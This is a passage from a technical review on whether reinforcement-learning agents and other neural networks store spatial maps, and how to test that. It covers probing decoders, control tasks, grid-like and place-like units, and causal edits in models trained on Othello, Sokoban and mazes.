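Menezes and colleagues approximated these entries with neural networks and tested them in a ten-by-ten grid and a maze like Tolman's. The agents made 50 trips without a reward and then 50 with one. In targeted pre-exposure, each unrewarded trip ended when the agent reached the future reward site. In continuous pre-exposure, the agent started from several places and explored until time ran out. In mistargeted pre-exposure, which the researchers tested only in the grid, trips ended at the wrong place.

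Agents with any of these kinds of pre-exposure generally learned faster than agents with none, and targeted pre-exposure helped most. With image inputs, the mistargeted agents did worst at first. Rats behaved similarly in an earlier experiment where they had to find a hidden platform in water. Rats placed beforehand on a platform in the wrong location were slower than untrained rats at first, but soon overtook them.

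The differences between kinds of pre-exposure disappeared when the researchers used Dyna-DQN, an algorithm that learns from replayed moves but doesn't store expected future visits. This supports their explanation that the successor representation preserves habits from the exploration phase. They also tried one-way doors, which stop an agent from going back. With a limit of 500 steps per trip, successor-representation agents that had explored with the doors could later master the maze without them, but those that had explored without doors could not.

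The advantage of targeted pre-exposure may be partly built into the program. In the targeted and mistargeted versions, the program also replayed a move from the final place to itself, to imitate the time that rats spent confined there. This directly raises the expected number of visits to that place. An agent rewarded for coverage has no fixed destination, so it is more like the continuous group, which gained less from exploring.

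A successor representation also contains less information than a full map. Menezes and colleagues point out that it doesn't store which place follows each action, which makes it hard to generate and compare several routes. An agent that learned one while exploring might quickly find a good way to a new goal but be slow to find a detour when a door is shut.

### Crossing the three causes

The most direct way to separate reward from prediction is to train networks with and without each of them on the same experience. *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (Fang and Stachenfeld, 2023) did half of this comparison, using a goal reward. The agent had to find a hidden reward in an eight-by-eight grid, and it learned from moves that a random policy had made. It could learn this way because it used Q-learning, which can estimate the value of actions that the learner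 didn't choose.

With the goal reward alone, the network tended to use more of its representational space for places near the goal. Adding a prediction loss made its representation follow the overall layout of the grid more closely. A third version learned only to keep the representations of different places apart, and it spaced them evenly whether or not the places were neighbours. The prediction loss must therefore have done more than keep places distinct. Networks that predicted further ahead also learned faster when the goal moved. However, the input was an overhead picture of the agent's location, so the network never had to infer its location from partial views.

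The table shows the closest existing comparison for each kind of reward.

| Reward | Without a prediction loss | With a prediction loss | Same experience for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reproducing current inputs gives little spatial tuning (Recanatesi and colleagues) | Units become tuned to location, and position is easy to decode | Yes |
| Goal | Places near the goal take up more space (Fang and Stachenfeld) | The representation follows the overall layout | Yes, from a random policy |
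| Exploration | Memory holds few facts about objects (Das and colleagues) | One of two prediction methods adds many more facts | No, each agent chose its own path |

The exploration row is the least complete, because the questions Das and colleagues asked barely tested knowledge of the room's layout. No published study seems to have given both kinds of explorer the same paths and compared how much of the layout they stored.

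To fill this gap, researchers could record an explorer and a goal-seeker in the same buildings, then train three new networks on each set of recordings. These networks would never choose their own movements. One would learn action values for a first-visit reward, one would learn to predict the images several steps ahead, and one would learn both. Researchers can calculate the first-visit reward for any recorded path, so the goal-seeker's recordings would work too. They would then give all six networks the same paths through unfamiliar buildings and measure how much of the layout each one had stored.

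If the network trained only on the first-visit reward stored about as much about the layout as the predictive one, the reward alone would be enough for a network to learn the layout. If it stored little from either set of recordings while the predictive network stored a lot, the reward would mainly help by sending the agent to informative places. If all three networks stored more when trained on the explorer's recordings, that would point to experience. The researchers could then repeat the training with recordings trimmed to equal coverage, to check whether the networks stored more only because they had seen more rooms.

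## How can a map be read out of a network's activity?

Researchers would need a probe to compare what those six networks had stored. A probe's score depends on the network, but also on the decoder, the test buildings and how researchers count errors, so an accurate floor plan may depend little on the agent's memory.

### From a frozen policy to a floor plan

To probe an explorer such as the drone in *Remember to be Curious*, researchers would freeze its policy and sort their buildings into three groups: those the agent has trained in, those used to train the decoder, and those kept for the final test. Each building must stay in one group, because hidden states from consecutive steps are nearly identical. If the researchers divided individual steps at random, the decoder could do well by matching each test step to a neighbouring step in its training data.

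Wijmans and colleagues trained the map decoder for their blind agents in the agents' training houses, on hidden states from 30 evenly spaced steps per trip, and tested it in houses that were new to both agent and decoder. For an agent with a camera, it would be safer to train the decoder in a third group of houses that the agent hasn't seen. Such an agent may recognize its training houses, and a decoder trained there could rely on patterns of activity that don't occur in new ones.

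The simulator supplies the correct answers at every recorded step, and what a good score can show depends on what the decoder predicts. An agent can track its position relative to the start by path integration alone, so decoding that position doesn't show that it has a map. If the decoder can recover which cells the agent has visited, the agent has kept a record of places. If it can recover which cells are free space, the agent has stored the information in an occupancy grid. To test for connections, researchers can give the decoder the hidden state and the coordinates of two places, and have it predict whether a door or corridor joins them directly. Half the pairs should be joined and half separated by a wall, all at similar distances. Otherwise the decoder could score well by predicting a connection whenever two places are close together.

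An agent trained to explore would benefit most from storing the distance to the nearest unexplored edge, where floor it has seen meets floor it hasn't. This distance tends to grow during an episode, so a decoder could guess it well from the step number alone. Researchers can prevent this by testing the decoder on hidden states from the same step of different episodes.

Another choice is whether to measure places from the start or from the agent. Suppose the hidden state stores the agent's position (x, y) and heading θ relative to the start, with separate units for x, y, cos θ and sin θ. The distance by which the start lies ahead of the agent is then

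−(x cos θ + y sin θ)

A linear decoder only adds up weighted activities, so it can't multiply the agent's x-coordinate by cos θ, where θ is the agent's heading. It would recover the agent's position relative to the start perfectly, but not the start's position relative to the agent. A non-linear decoder could recover both.

### Why a random network can score well

A simple recurrent network updates its hidden state h from the latest observation x with

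hₜ = tanh(Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ)

where A and B are tables of weights. While the activity is small, tanh changes it very little, so the hidden state is roughly

hₜ ≈ Bxₜ + ABxₜ₋₁ + A²Bxₜ₋₂ + …

The activity of an untrained recurrent network is a weighted sum of past observations. The random weights scramble the observations but usually don't erase the recent ones, so a decoder can learn to unscramble them. If the observations include the agent's movements north and east, even a linear decoder can add up the recent movements and estimate how far the agent has travelled. A decoder can therefore find a position in the activity of a network that has not learned anything.

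An untrained network's traces of past observations fade, however. If each step multiplies old traces by 0.9, an observation keeps about 12 per cent of its strength after 20 steps and 0.5 per cent after 50. Comparing the agent with an untrained control is therefore most informative for things the agent saw long ago. Researchers could separately score walls last seen 10, 100 and 500 steps earlier, instead of averaging over the whole floor plan.

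Research on language shows how much of a probe's accuracy can come from a layer's input rather than from anything the layer has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a linear probe to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activity of ELMo, a trained language network. The probe was right 97.2 per cent of the time on ELMo's first recurrent layer, and 96.3 per cent of the time on a recurrent network with random weights that received ELMo's word vectors. Without this control, the 97.2 per cent would look like strong evidence that the recurrent layer had learned grammar.

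### What each control rules out

An untrained control tests only one alternative explanation. The table lists others that researchers would need to test in an explorer. Each test changes either the decoder's input or what it has to predict.

| Control | What the decoder gets | What an equally good score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Activity of a random-weight copy on the same walk | Training may have added nothing that this decoder can read |
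| Shuffled episodes | The trained network's activity from a different walk | The decoder has learned what an average building looks like |
| Recent observations | The last few raw observations | The agent need not have remembered anything older |
| Position alone | The agent's true position and heading | The decoder infers the layout from where the agent is |
| Random labels | The real activity, with arbitrary answers to learn | The decoder can memorize answers that have nothing to do with layout |

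Researchers should train a new decoder of the same design for each control, since a decoder trained on real hidden states might fail on shuffled or raw inputs merely because they are unfamiliar. They can also train one on the complete history of observations to estimate an upper limit on how much of the layout could be worked out. If the agent never looked into the bathroom, for example, researchers can't judge its memory from a poor drawing of that room. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of these methods, describes upper limits of this kind.

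Hewitt and Liang introduced the control with random labels. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. They then subtracted the score on this control task from the score on the real one, and called the difference selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

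The linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small non-linear network scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the non-linear one could have achieved this largely by memorizing.

To adapt this control to navigation, researchers have to attach the random labels to something that recurs across buildings, as words recur across sentences. If they gave every building its own random floor plan, no decoder could predict the plans of new buildings, however good it was at memorizing. For example, they could divide the area around the start into one-metre squares and give each square a random colour that is the same in every building. The decoder would then have to name the colour of the agent's current square. A decoder that can do this can also memorize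 that a square four metres north of the start is usually blocked, and draw a wall there even if the agent has no memory of one. Belinkov notes that control tasks are well suited to facts about single words, but that it is less clear how to apply them more broadly.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to selectivity because accuracy on the control task depends on the model as well as the probe. This accuracy dropped substantially when the model was replaced with one that had random weights. An explorer's hidden state could give a low score on the coloured squares because it stores position imprecisely. Selectivity is therefore safer for choosing between decoders of the same network than for comparing two networks.

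Even so, Hewitt and Liang's comparison of networks suggests that a tie with an untrained control is not conclusive. Linear probes were 96.6 per cent accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent accurate on the random network, but their selectivity was 31.4 on the former and 20.6 on the latter. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probes relied less on recognizing individual words in the trained layer, so the similar scores had different causes.

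A low score is also hard to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on probing language models, points out that a failed linear probe shows only that a fact is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network. Researchers would need to probe both the running memory and several layers of the transformer before concluding that the drone has no map.

### How much work should the decoder do?

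Belinkov describes a disagreement about how powerful a decoder, or probe, should be. Some researchers favor the most powerful probe because it best estimates how much information the network contains. Others prefer simple probes, which recover only information that is easy to read. Both can be useful here. A powerful probe tests whether a layout is present at all, and a simple one tests whether the network has already put it into a convenient form, but neither shows that the policy uses the layout.

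Linear decoders are not always small. The blind agents' hidden state has 3,072 numbers, and the grid that Wijmans and colleagues decoded has 96 by 96 cells, or 9,216. A linear decoder with a separate set of weights for every cell would need

3,072 × 9,216 ≈ 28.3 million weights

Their non-linear decoder first compressed the hidden state to 512 numbers. The two layers that did this and prepared the rough map had about 3.9 million weights. Hewitt and Liang found that such compression can do little harm. When they made a linear probe compress its input to ten numbers, its accuracy fell from 97.2 to 97.0 per cent, while its accuracy on the control task fell from 71.2 to 64.0 per cent.

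A powerful decoder can also fill in typical house layouts itself, as the blind agents' decoder may have done when it drew unvisited walls. Testing it on pairs of houses would help to separate the agent's memory from these typical layouts. The two houses in a pair would be identical except that a doorway near the start is open in one and walled up in the other. Researchers would move the agent past this spot and then along the same 200-step path in both houses, with nothing different in view after the first few steps. At the end, the decoder would predict whether the doorway was open. A decoder that relies only on typical layouts would give the same answer for both houses, so it would be right exactly half the time. A decoder that did much better would have to be using something the agent kept from the start of the path, though this could be a remembered view rather than part of a map.

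Belinkov also describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy on whether a network stores only what its task requires. They trained language models on data where one property was of no use for the task, and a probe could still learn to predict that property. A similar experiment could train one explorer in buildings with many loops and another in buildings without loops, where an agent that can see which exit it came in by gains no coverage from a map, then test both on the same walks through new buildings. If connections between rooms were equally easy to decode from both explorers, the need for a map would be a poor explanation of why the information was there.

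### Two scores, opposite rankings

Suppose a test building has 1,000 cells, of which 800 are blocked and 200 are free. A cautious decoder marks a cell as free only when the evidence is strong. It finds 100 of the free cells and wrongly marks 10 blocked ones as free. A generous decoder finds 180 free cells, but also marks 240 blocked ones as free. Overlap for free cells is

overlap = correctly marked free / (correctly marked free + wrongly marked free + missed)

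For the cautious decoder, this is 100/(100 + 10 + 100), or 47.6 per cent. For the generous one, it is 180/(180 + 240 + 20), or 40.9 per cent.

The cautious decoder gets 100 of the 200 free cells and 790 of the 800 blocked ones right, so its balanced accuracy is (50 + 98.75)/2, or 74.4 per cent. The generous decoder gets 180 of the free cells and 560 of the blocked ones right, so its balanced accuracy is (90 + 70)/2, or 80 per cent. The table also includes a third decoder that marks every cell as blocked.

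| Decoder | Cells right | Overlap for free cells | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 89.0% | 47.6% | 74.4% |
| Generous | 74.0% | 40.9% | 80.0% |
| Marks everything blocked | 80.0% | 0% | 50.0% |

The cautious decoder scores higher on overlap, and the generous one scores higher on balanced accuracy. The generous decoder wrongly marks 240 blocked cells as free. These errors outnumber all the truly free cells in the building, so they greatly increase the denominator of the overlap score. But they make up only 30 per cent of the blocked cells, so they lower balanced accuracy by 15 points. The share of cells that a decoder gets right is a worse measure than either, because it ranks a decoder with no information above the generous one.

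Overlap also depends on the type of cell. For blocked cells, the decoder that marks everything as blocked scores 80 per cent, while the generous decoder scores only 68. A published overlap score means little without the type of cell and the share of cells of that type.

Both decoders could be reading the same hidden state, with different thresholds for marking a cell as free. Training also affects this threshold. For example, Wijmans and colleagues weighted blocked cells three times as heavily as free ones, which makes a decoder less likely to mark a cell as free. The two measures ranked their sighted agent and its untrained control in opposite orders. Comparing two networks at every possible threshold would show whether one contains more information.

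Neither measure shows whether the decoded map is useful for navigation. If two rooms are joined only by a doorway two cells wide, a decoder that got only those two cells wrong could score 99 per cent on overlap and 99.5 on balanced accuracy, yet its map would have no route between the rooms. Researchers could test for this by choosing pairs of places, finding the shortest route between them on the decoded map, and checking whether that route is open in the real building.

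### Units that look like brain cells

Researchers can also look at one unit at a time, without training a decoder. They average the unit's activity at each location and plot the averages on a floor plan. A place-like unit is active mainly in one area, like the place cells of the hippocampus. A grid-like unit is active at many spots arranged in a regular triangular pattern, like the grid cells of the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring brain region.

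Two studies from 2018 made such units prominent in research on artificial networks. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei trained networks to path-integrate and found units with square patterns in square arenas and triangular patterns in triangular ones. Banino and colleagues found grid-like units in an LSTM trained on path integration, then trained a navigation agent that used them. Because all these networks were trained directly to track position, we could infer little from their grid-like units about agents trained on an exploration reward, even if the task alone produced those units.

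Researchers disagree about whether training a network to path-integrate produces grid-like units. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reported that recurrent networks trained on this task develop triangular grids if their units can't have negative activity. But in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete found that networks trained on it almost never developed grid-like units, even though almost all of them learned the task. The exceptions were networks with target outputs that the researchers had chosen and fine-tuned to produce grids, and the resulting units still lacked key properties of grid cells in the brain.

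Fiete explains in the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) that the grids depend on very specific requirements for the output units. If researchers relax any of these requirements, grids usually fail to appear, although the network still solves the task. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues restated and extended this challenge in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023).

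Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied to the criticism in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Their earlier paper had already used a mathematical theory of pattern formation to explain when grids should appear, including the role of the ban on negative activity. If that theory is right, it predicts the sensitivity to design choices. But grids still aren't a good test for a map, because some networks tracked position without grid-like units.

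Place-like units are no better evidence, because they can appear without any navigation task. Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, fed a simulated animal's camera images into a model that extracts slowly changing features. The model developed units tuned to place, to heading or to the spot in view, depending only on how the animal moved. Mok and Love (2019), in *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells*, obtained place-like and grid-like units from a general clustering algorithm that was originally a model of how people learn concepts.

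*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* notes that recurrent networks can also develop place-like units when they learn to reproduce what they sense. This seems to conflict with Recanatesi and colleagues' comparison, where networks trained to reproduce their current readings showed little tuning to location. Whether place-like units appear may depend on details of the inputs and training, which is another reason not to conclude much from the units alone.

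Luo, Mok and Love found units tuned to location even in vision networks with random weights, and removing those units had little effect. To see how such tuning can arise, suppose the only red wall in a building is in the kitchen. A unit that responds to large patches of red will look like a place cell for the kitchen, but it will also respond in a bedroom if someone paints a wall there red.

A network can also encode position without any units that look like place cells or grid cells. If one unit's activity rose steadily from west to east and another's from south to north, a linear decoder could read the agent's exact position from the two together. Single units can help researchers choose what to test, but a whole-network probe with controls is better evidence of what the agent has stored.

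### A maze in a language model's activity

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to decode what they call a cognitive map from GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI. The model received a maze as text, with one symbol per cell, and had to move to a goal one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. The model could reason in writing before each move.

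The researchers recorded the model's activity at the end of the prompt and again at the end of its reasoning. Their probe received this activity and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every cell produced a map. On 11-by-11 mazes, a non-linear probe labelled 75.7 per cent of cells correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe.

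The decoded maps were blurry. The probe marked the true goal cell as the goal in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on maze size, but it often marked neighbouring cells as goals too. The cell it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true position, even in the largest mazes. The probe was noticeably worse at identifying walls.

Arghal and colleagues conclude from the gap between the probes that the model stores the maze non-linearly. But the linear probe's design may explain much of the gap. The probe adds up one contribution from the activity and one from each coordinate, so the cells it labels as walls always form a single block with no holes or dents. It can't label the cells around a room as walls and the cells inside as open, even if the activity encodes every wall in the simplest possible form. A separate linear probe for each cell would be a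 fairer test.

The non-linear probe, in contrast, can get part of the map from the coordinates. A wall runs round the edge of each maze, taking up 40 of the 121 cells in an 11-by-11 maze. Given the size of the maze, the probe can label all 40 without any information about them from the model. Arghal and colleagues describe no control with random weights or random labels for these maps, so it is unclear how much of the 75.7 per cent reflects what the model learned to represent.

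Across all the mazes, the non-linear probe's accuracy fell from 75 per cent before reasoning to 60 per cent after it, while the model's next move became easier to decode. A probe that predicted the next ten moves got the first one right 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent after. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing the surroundings to choosing an action. If something similar happens in an exploring agent, a map might be easier to find as the agent approaches a junction than just after it has chosen a door.

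The researchers also compared the model's moves with the decoded maps. On average, 82.5 per cent of its moves were optimal on these maps, slightly fewer than the roughly 87 per cent that were optimal in the true maze. Of the moves that were wrong in the true maze, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map, which the researchers take as a sign that many errors came from a faulty picture of the maze. But a wrong move may be right on an inaccurate map by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good on open floor. Randomly altering the true maze until it was as inaccurate as the decoded maps would give a baseline for how often that happens. Replacing the recorded activity at any single layer never changed the model's choice.

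The study provides little evidence about exploration because the whole maze was in the prompt, so the model had nothing to discover or remember. The researchers also tried mazes that were hidden until the agent came near, but GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, both kept retracing their steps and entering dead ends they had already seen. The researchers left these mazes to future work because it would have been hard to tell poor navigation from a lack of goals.

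### One memory, two probes

*Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, October 2026) measured how much the choice of probe matters in FloWM, a world model that learns to predict video. Its designers gave it an explicit memory, a top-down grid of 33 by 33 cells centred on the agent, with 256 learned features per cell. The grid has five copies, one for objects that stand still and one for each of four directions of movement.

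In the test, six coloured blocks slide around a room and bounce off the walls. FloWM sees 70 frames, then predicts the next 70 from the agent's actions alone. At each predicted step, a probe estimates which cell each block is in, and only the exact cell counts as correct. Guessing would succeed less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

The researchers read the same memory with two probes. A single-cell probe applies one linear formula with 1,282 weights to each cell separately. A convolutional probe takes the whole grid as input and has about 7 million weights for each colour of block, more than half as many as FloWM itself.

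| Probe | Blocks in the camera's field of view | Blocks outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Single-cell | 95.7% | 66.1% |
| Convolutional | 96.5% | 88.6% |

For about a quarter of the hidden blocks that the larger probe found, the memory did not store the block's position in a simple form in the block's own cell, so the probe had to combine neighbouring cells or use a non-linear formula. McMillen and Yilmaz point out that their probes differ in both reach and size, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

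They also compared FloWM with a node memory, which stores each block's position and velocity as numbers. The node memory found 90.8 per cent of the hidden blocks, about 2 points more than FloWM with the larger probe and 25 more than FloWM with the smaller one. The node memory had an unfair advantage, because it got the visible blocks' positions from the simulator, while FloWM had to work from images. Still, the choice of probe alone determined whether the gap between the two memories looked small or large.

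Both probes did better on blocks in the field of view, although neither FloWM nor the probes received new frames during the prediction phase. McMillen and Yilmaz attribute this to FloWM predicting each frame and writing it back into its memory, which refreshes the cells in front of the agent. They therefore recommend comparing memories only on objects out of view. The same rule would suit an exploring agent with a camera, since its current image could supply much of the layout in front of it.

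The study also shows why decoders need to be tested on data they weren't trained on. When the researchers added faster and diagonal movements, they trained new probes on FloWM's memory of these videos. The probes were right 93 per cent of the time on their training videos but only 6.2 per cent on new ones. The low score could mean that the memory had lost the blocks or that the probe had learned badly. But the error in FloWM's predicted frames, which can be measured without a probe, was 23 times higher than with the original movements, so the memory itself was evidently failing, at least in part.

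FloWM's grid was built in, so finding positions there doesn't show that a general-purpose hidden state would develop a grid. An explorer might instead keep something closer to nodes, such as a short list of rooms and the doors between them. A decoder that draws every cell would have to turn this list into a floor plan, and might fail even if the list was perfect. Researchers could train a second decoder of similar size to predict only which rooms connect. If it did well in new buildings where the first did badly, and beat the same controls, the explorer would probably have a topological map without a metric one.

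## How can one show that the agent uses the map?

A probe that draws an accurate floor plan and beats every control still shows only that the information is there. Suppose that two units in an explorer's hidden state both rise by 1 after it visits the kitchen. A probe that adds the two units can tell perfectly whether the agent has been there. But if the policy scores the kitchen door by subtracting one unit from the other, the two changes cancel out, and the record has no effect on the agent's choice. More generally, if the next layer multiplies the hidden state h by a table of weights W, that layer's output is unaffected by any change v for which

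W(h + v) = Wh

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call the set of such changes the null-space of W. In a recurrent network, information in the null-space could still matter later, because the network also uses its current hidden state to compute the next one.

To find out whether the policy uses the record, researchers need an intervention, which they can make in three main ways.

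### Erasing, patching and editing

To erase a piece of information, researchers first find the direction u, a vector of length 1, along which the hidden state varies with it. The reading u·h is then the network's value for that information. At every step they replace the reading with its average m over many episodes:

h′ = h − (u·h − m)u

If the information occupies several directions (a subspace), researchers erase each one. An agent that relies on its record of visited rooms should then re-enter those rooms more often. Erasing can show that the information matters, but not whether the agent uses it as a map.

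Patching replaces activity in one episode with activity from another. The researchers record a source episode in which the agent hasn't visited the kitchen, pause a target episode in which it has, and copy all or part of the source's hidden state into the target. The memory transplant between blind agents was a patch of the whole state. Such a patch also changes the agent's record of its position and of every other room. To change one fact, researchers can patch a single direction:

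h′ = h_target + (u·h_source − u·h_target)u

If the reading is −2 in the source and 2 in the target, this subtracts 4u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Grant and colleagues describe distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions to swap. It freezes the network, adjusts the directions until the swaps produce the behaviour that a hypothesis predicts, and then tests them on new pairs of episodes. They also cite an argument that a sufficiently powerful non-linear version could match a network to almost any hypothesis, which is a good reason to keep the method linear.

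*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) combines patching with a form of erasing in a recurrent navigation policy. The agent typically took about 250 steps to converge on a solution when it started afresh, and about 50 when it was given a hidden state from a run that had already converged. When the researchers randomized the main directions that a statistical analysis had found in that state, the agent again took about 250 steps. The remaining directions were irrelevant to the task. If the randomizing had simply broken the network, the agent would probably have done worse than when it started afresh. The policy therefore seems to use something stored in the main directions, though it could be a route rather than a map.

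The third method, editing, doesn't need a source episode. Researchers take the direction w that a probe uses to recognize a fact and push the activity along it:

h′ = h + αw

Here α is the strength of the push. Most of the best-known evidence comes from such edits, but none of it comes from agents trained purely to explore.

### A board the network never saw

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The network received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict legal next moves. A non-linear probe could identify the contents of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network.

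To edit one square, the researchers adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 cases, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, where legal play could never produce the altered board, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorized the right answers for those boards, so this is strong evidence that it computes legal moves from its internal board.

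*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler representation of the same board. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe can read the board in this form, and adding a single vector at each layer is enough to edit a square. Flipping a disc this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and removing one reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

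The network probably doesn't rely only on the board to find legal moves. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Edits to the board still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. An explorer could likewise have both a map and a simpler rule, and editing the map might do nothing where the rule already determines the choice.

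In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on pairs of Othello-like games with different rules. They could edit a network's internal representation of one game's board using directions from a probe trained on the other game, nearly as well as with directions from a probe trained on the same game. The networks had evidently learned a way of representing the board that worked under both sets of rules.

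Even when a board can be decoded from a network, it can be a poor guide to the network's behavior. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a finding by Vafa and colleagues that an Othello network trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both openings led to the same board. The equivalent check for an exploration agent is to bring it to the same hall by different routes that visit the same rooms, and see whether the same edit to its internal map has the same effect each time.

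### Plans in Sokoban and passages in mazes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent trained on the game's reward for 250 million steps and sees the whole eight-by-eight board. Its designers gave it a recurrent memory shaped like the board, with three layers that each hold 32 numbers for every square.

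Linear probes could read two kinds of plan from each square's numbers: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either plan could also be "never". The researchers built two types of level, with 200 levels of each type made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Each level had a short route and a long one, either for the agent or for a box. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector to the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried vectors of similar size from probes with random weights.

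| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. Their success also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points over five random probes for the agent's route, so a single random vector would be a poor control.

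Another experiment is harder to explain as disruption. In 200 further levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor and makes the puzzle unsolvable. The agent solved none of these unless it had extra steps to compute before moving. Adding the vector for "step into the corridor" let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. Random damage is unlikely to make an agent better at a puzzle, so this is good evidence that the policy uses the plans. But the agent can see the whole board it is planning for, so it doesn't have to remember or discover the layout.

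Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied spatial layout itself in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They trained transformers to predict the path through small mazes without loops. The input listed every open passage as text, followed by the start and the goal. They then looked for features that marked particular passages, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the transformers' activity down into features, only a few of which are active at a time.

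In a model called Terry, a single feature marked each passage. Setting this feature high could make the model route its path through a wall, as if the passage were open. Across 200 examples per passage, adding a passage generally worked better than removing one. Another model, Stan, used one feature for each passage and a second shared by all passages. Activating only the passage-specific feature worked in 35 per cent of cases. Spies and colleagues think this explains why earlier edits with linear probes had failed in models of Stan's type, since the probe's direction also disturbed the shared feature. A failed edit may therefore mean that researchers chose the wrong direction, even if the probe was accurate.

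### Changes that don't show use

An edit that changes a network's output isn't enough to show that the agent uses the map. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models that learn to predict the next frames of Atari games. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND, compared with −1.21 for an untrained model and −1.31 for raw pixels. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.) The paddle's position could be read almost perfectly from both models, but also from raw pixels, where R² was 0.999.

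Zhang then pushed the activity in the fifth transformer layer of IRIS along the probes' directions while it processed Breakout. Stronger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a stronger push in almost any direction could change the predictions more, and the study reports no comparison with random directions. It also doesn't report whether a push towards "ball further left" made IRIS predict a ball further left. The paper gives no such results for DIAMOND, and neither test involved a policy choosing actions.

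Researchers can also edit the scene instead of the network. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studies an agent without memory, trained for 10 billion steps in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. The agent earned a reward of 1 the first time it reached each of 22 achievements in an episode, and gained or lost 0.1 when its health rose or fell. The researchers changed one thing in a scene and recorded the critic's estimate of future reward.

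Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. In 95.61 per cent of 3,483 scenes, the critic gave a higher value to having both the diamond and the pickaxe than to having either one alone or neither. For iron and a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67 per cent. In 99.31 per cent of scenes with a plant, the critic gave a higher value to a ripe plant than to an unripe one. This is good evidence that the critic has learned some of the game's rules, but the objects were all in the current observation, so the agent didn't have to remember anything. Naderi and colleagues note that the agent lacks a strong cognitive map.

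Each achievement is rewarded only once, much like a first visit in exploration, so the remaining reward depends on what the agent has already done. The critic can estimate the remaining reward from the tools and materials the agent is carrying. When the researchers swapped inventories between early and late scenes, the later inventory lowered the estimate in both scenes for 89.1 per cent of pairs. An agent rewarded for exploring carries no such inventory of the rooms it has visited, so it would need its own record of them.

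### Flipping one room

The flipped-room test uses an edit to test whether an exploring agent relies on such a record. Suppose an agent trained on a first-visit reward enters new buildings that share a floor plan but have different furniture and wallpaper. In each building, a hall has doors to a kitchen, a bedroom, a bathroom and a study. The researchers lock and unlock doors to control which rooms the agent visits before it returns to the hall.

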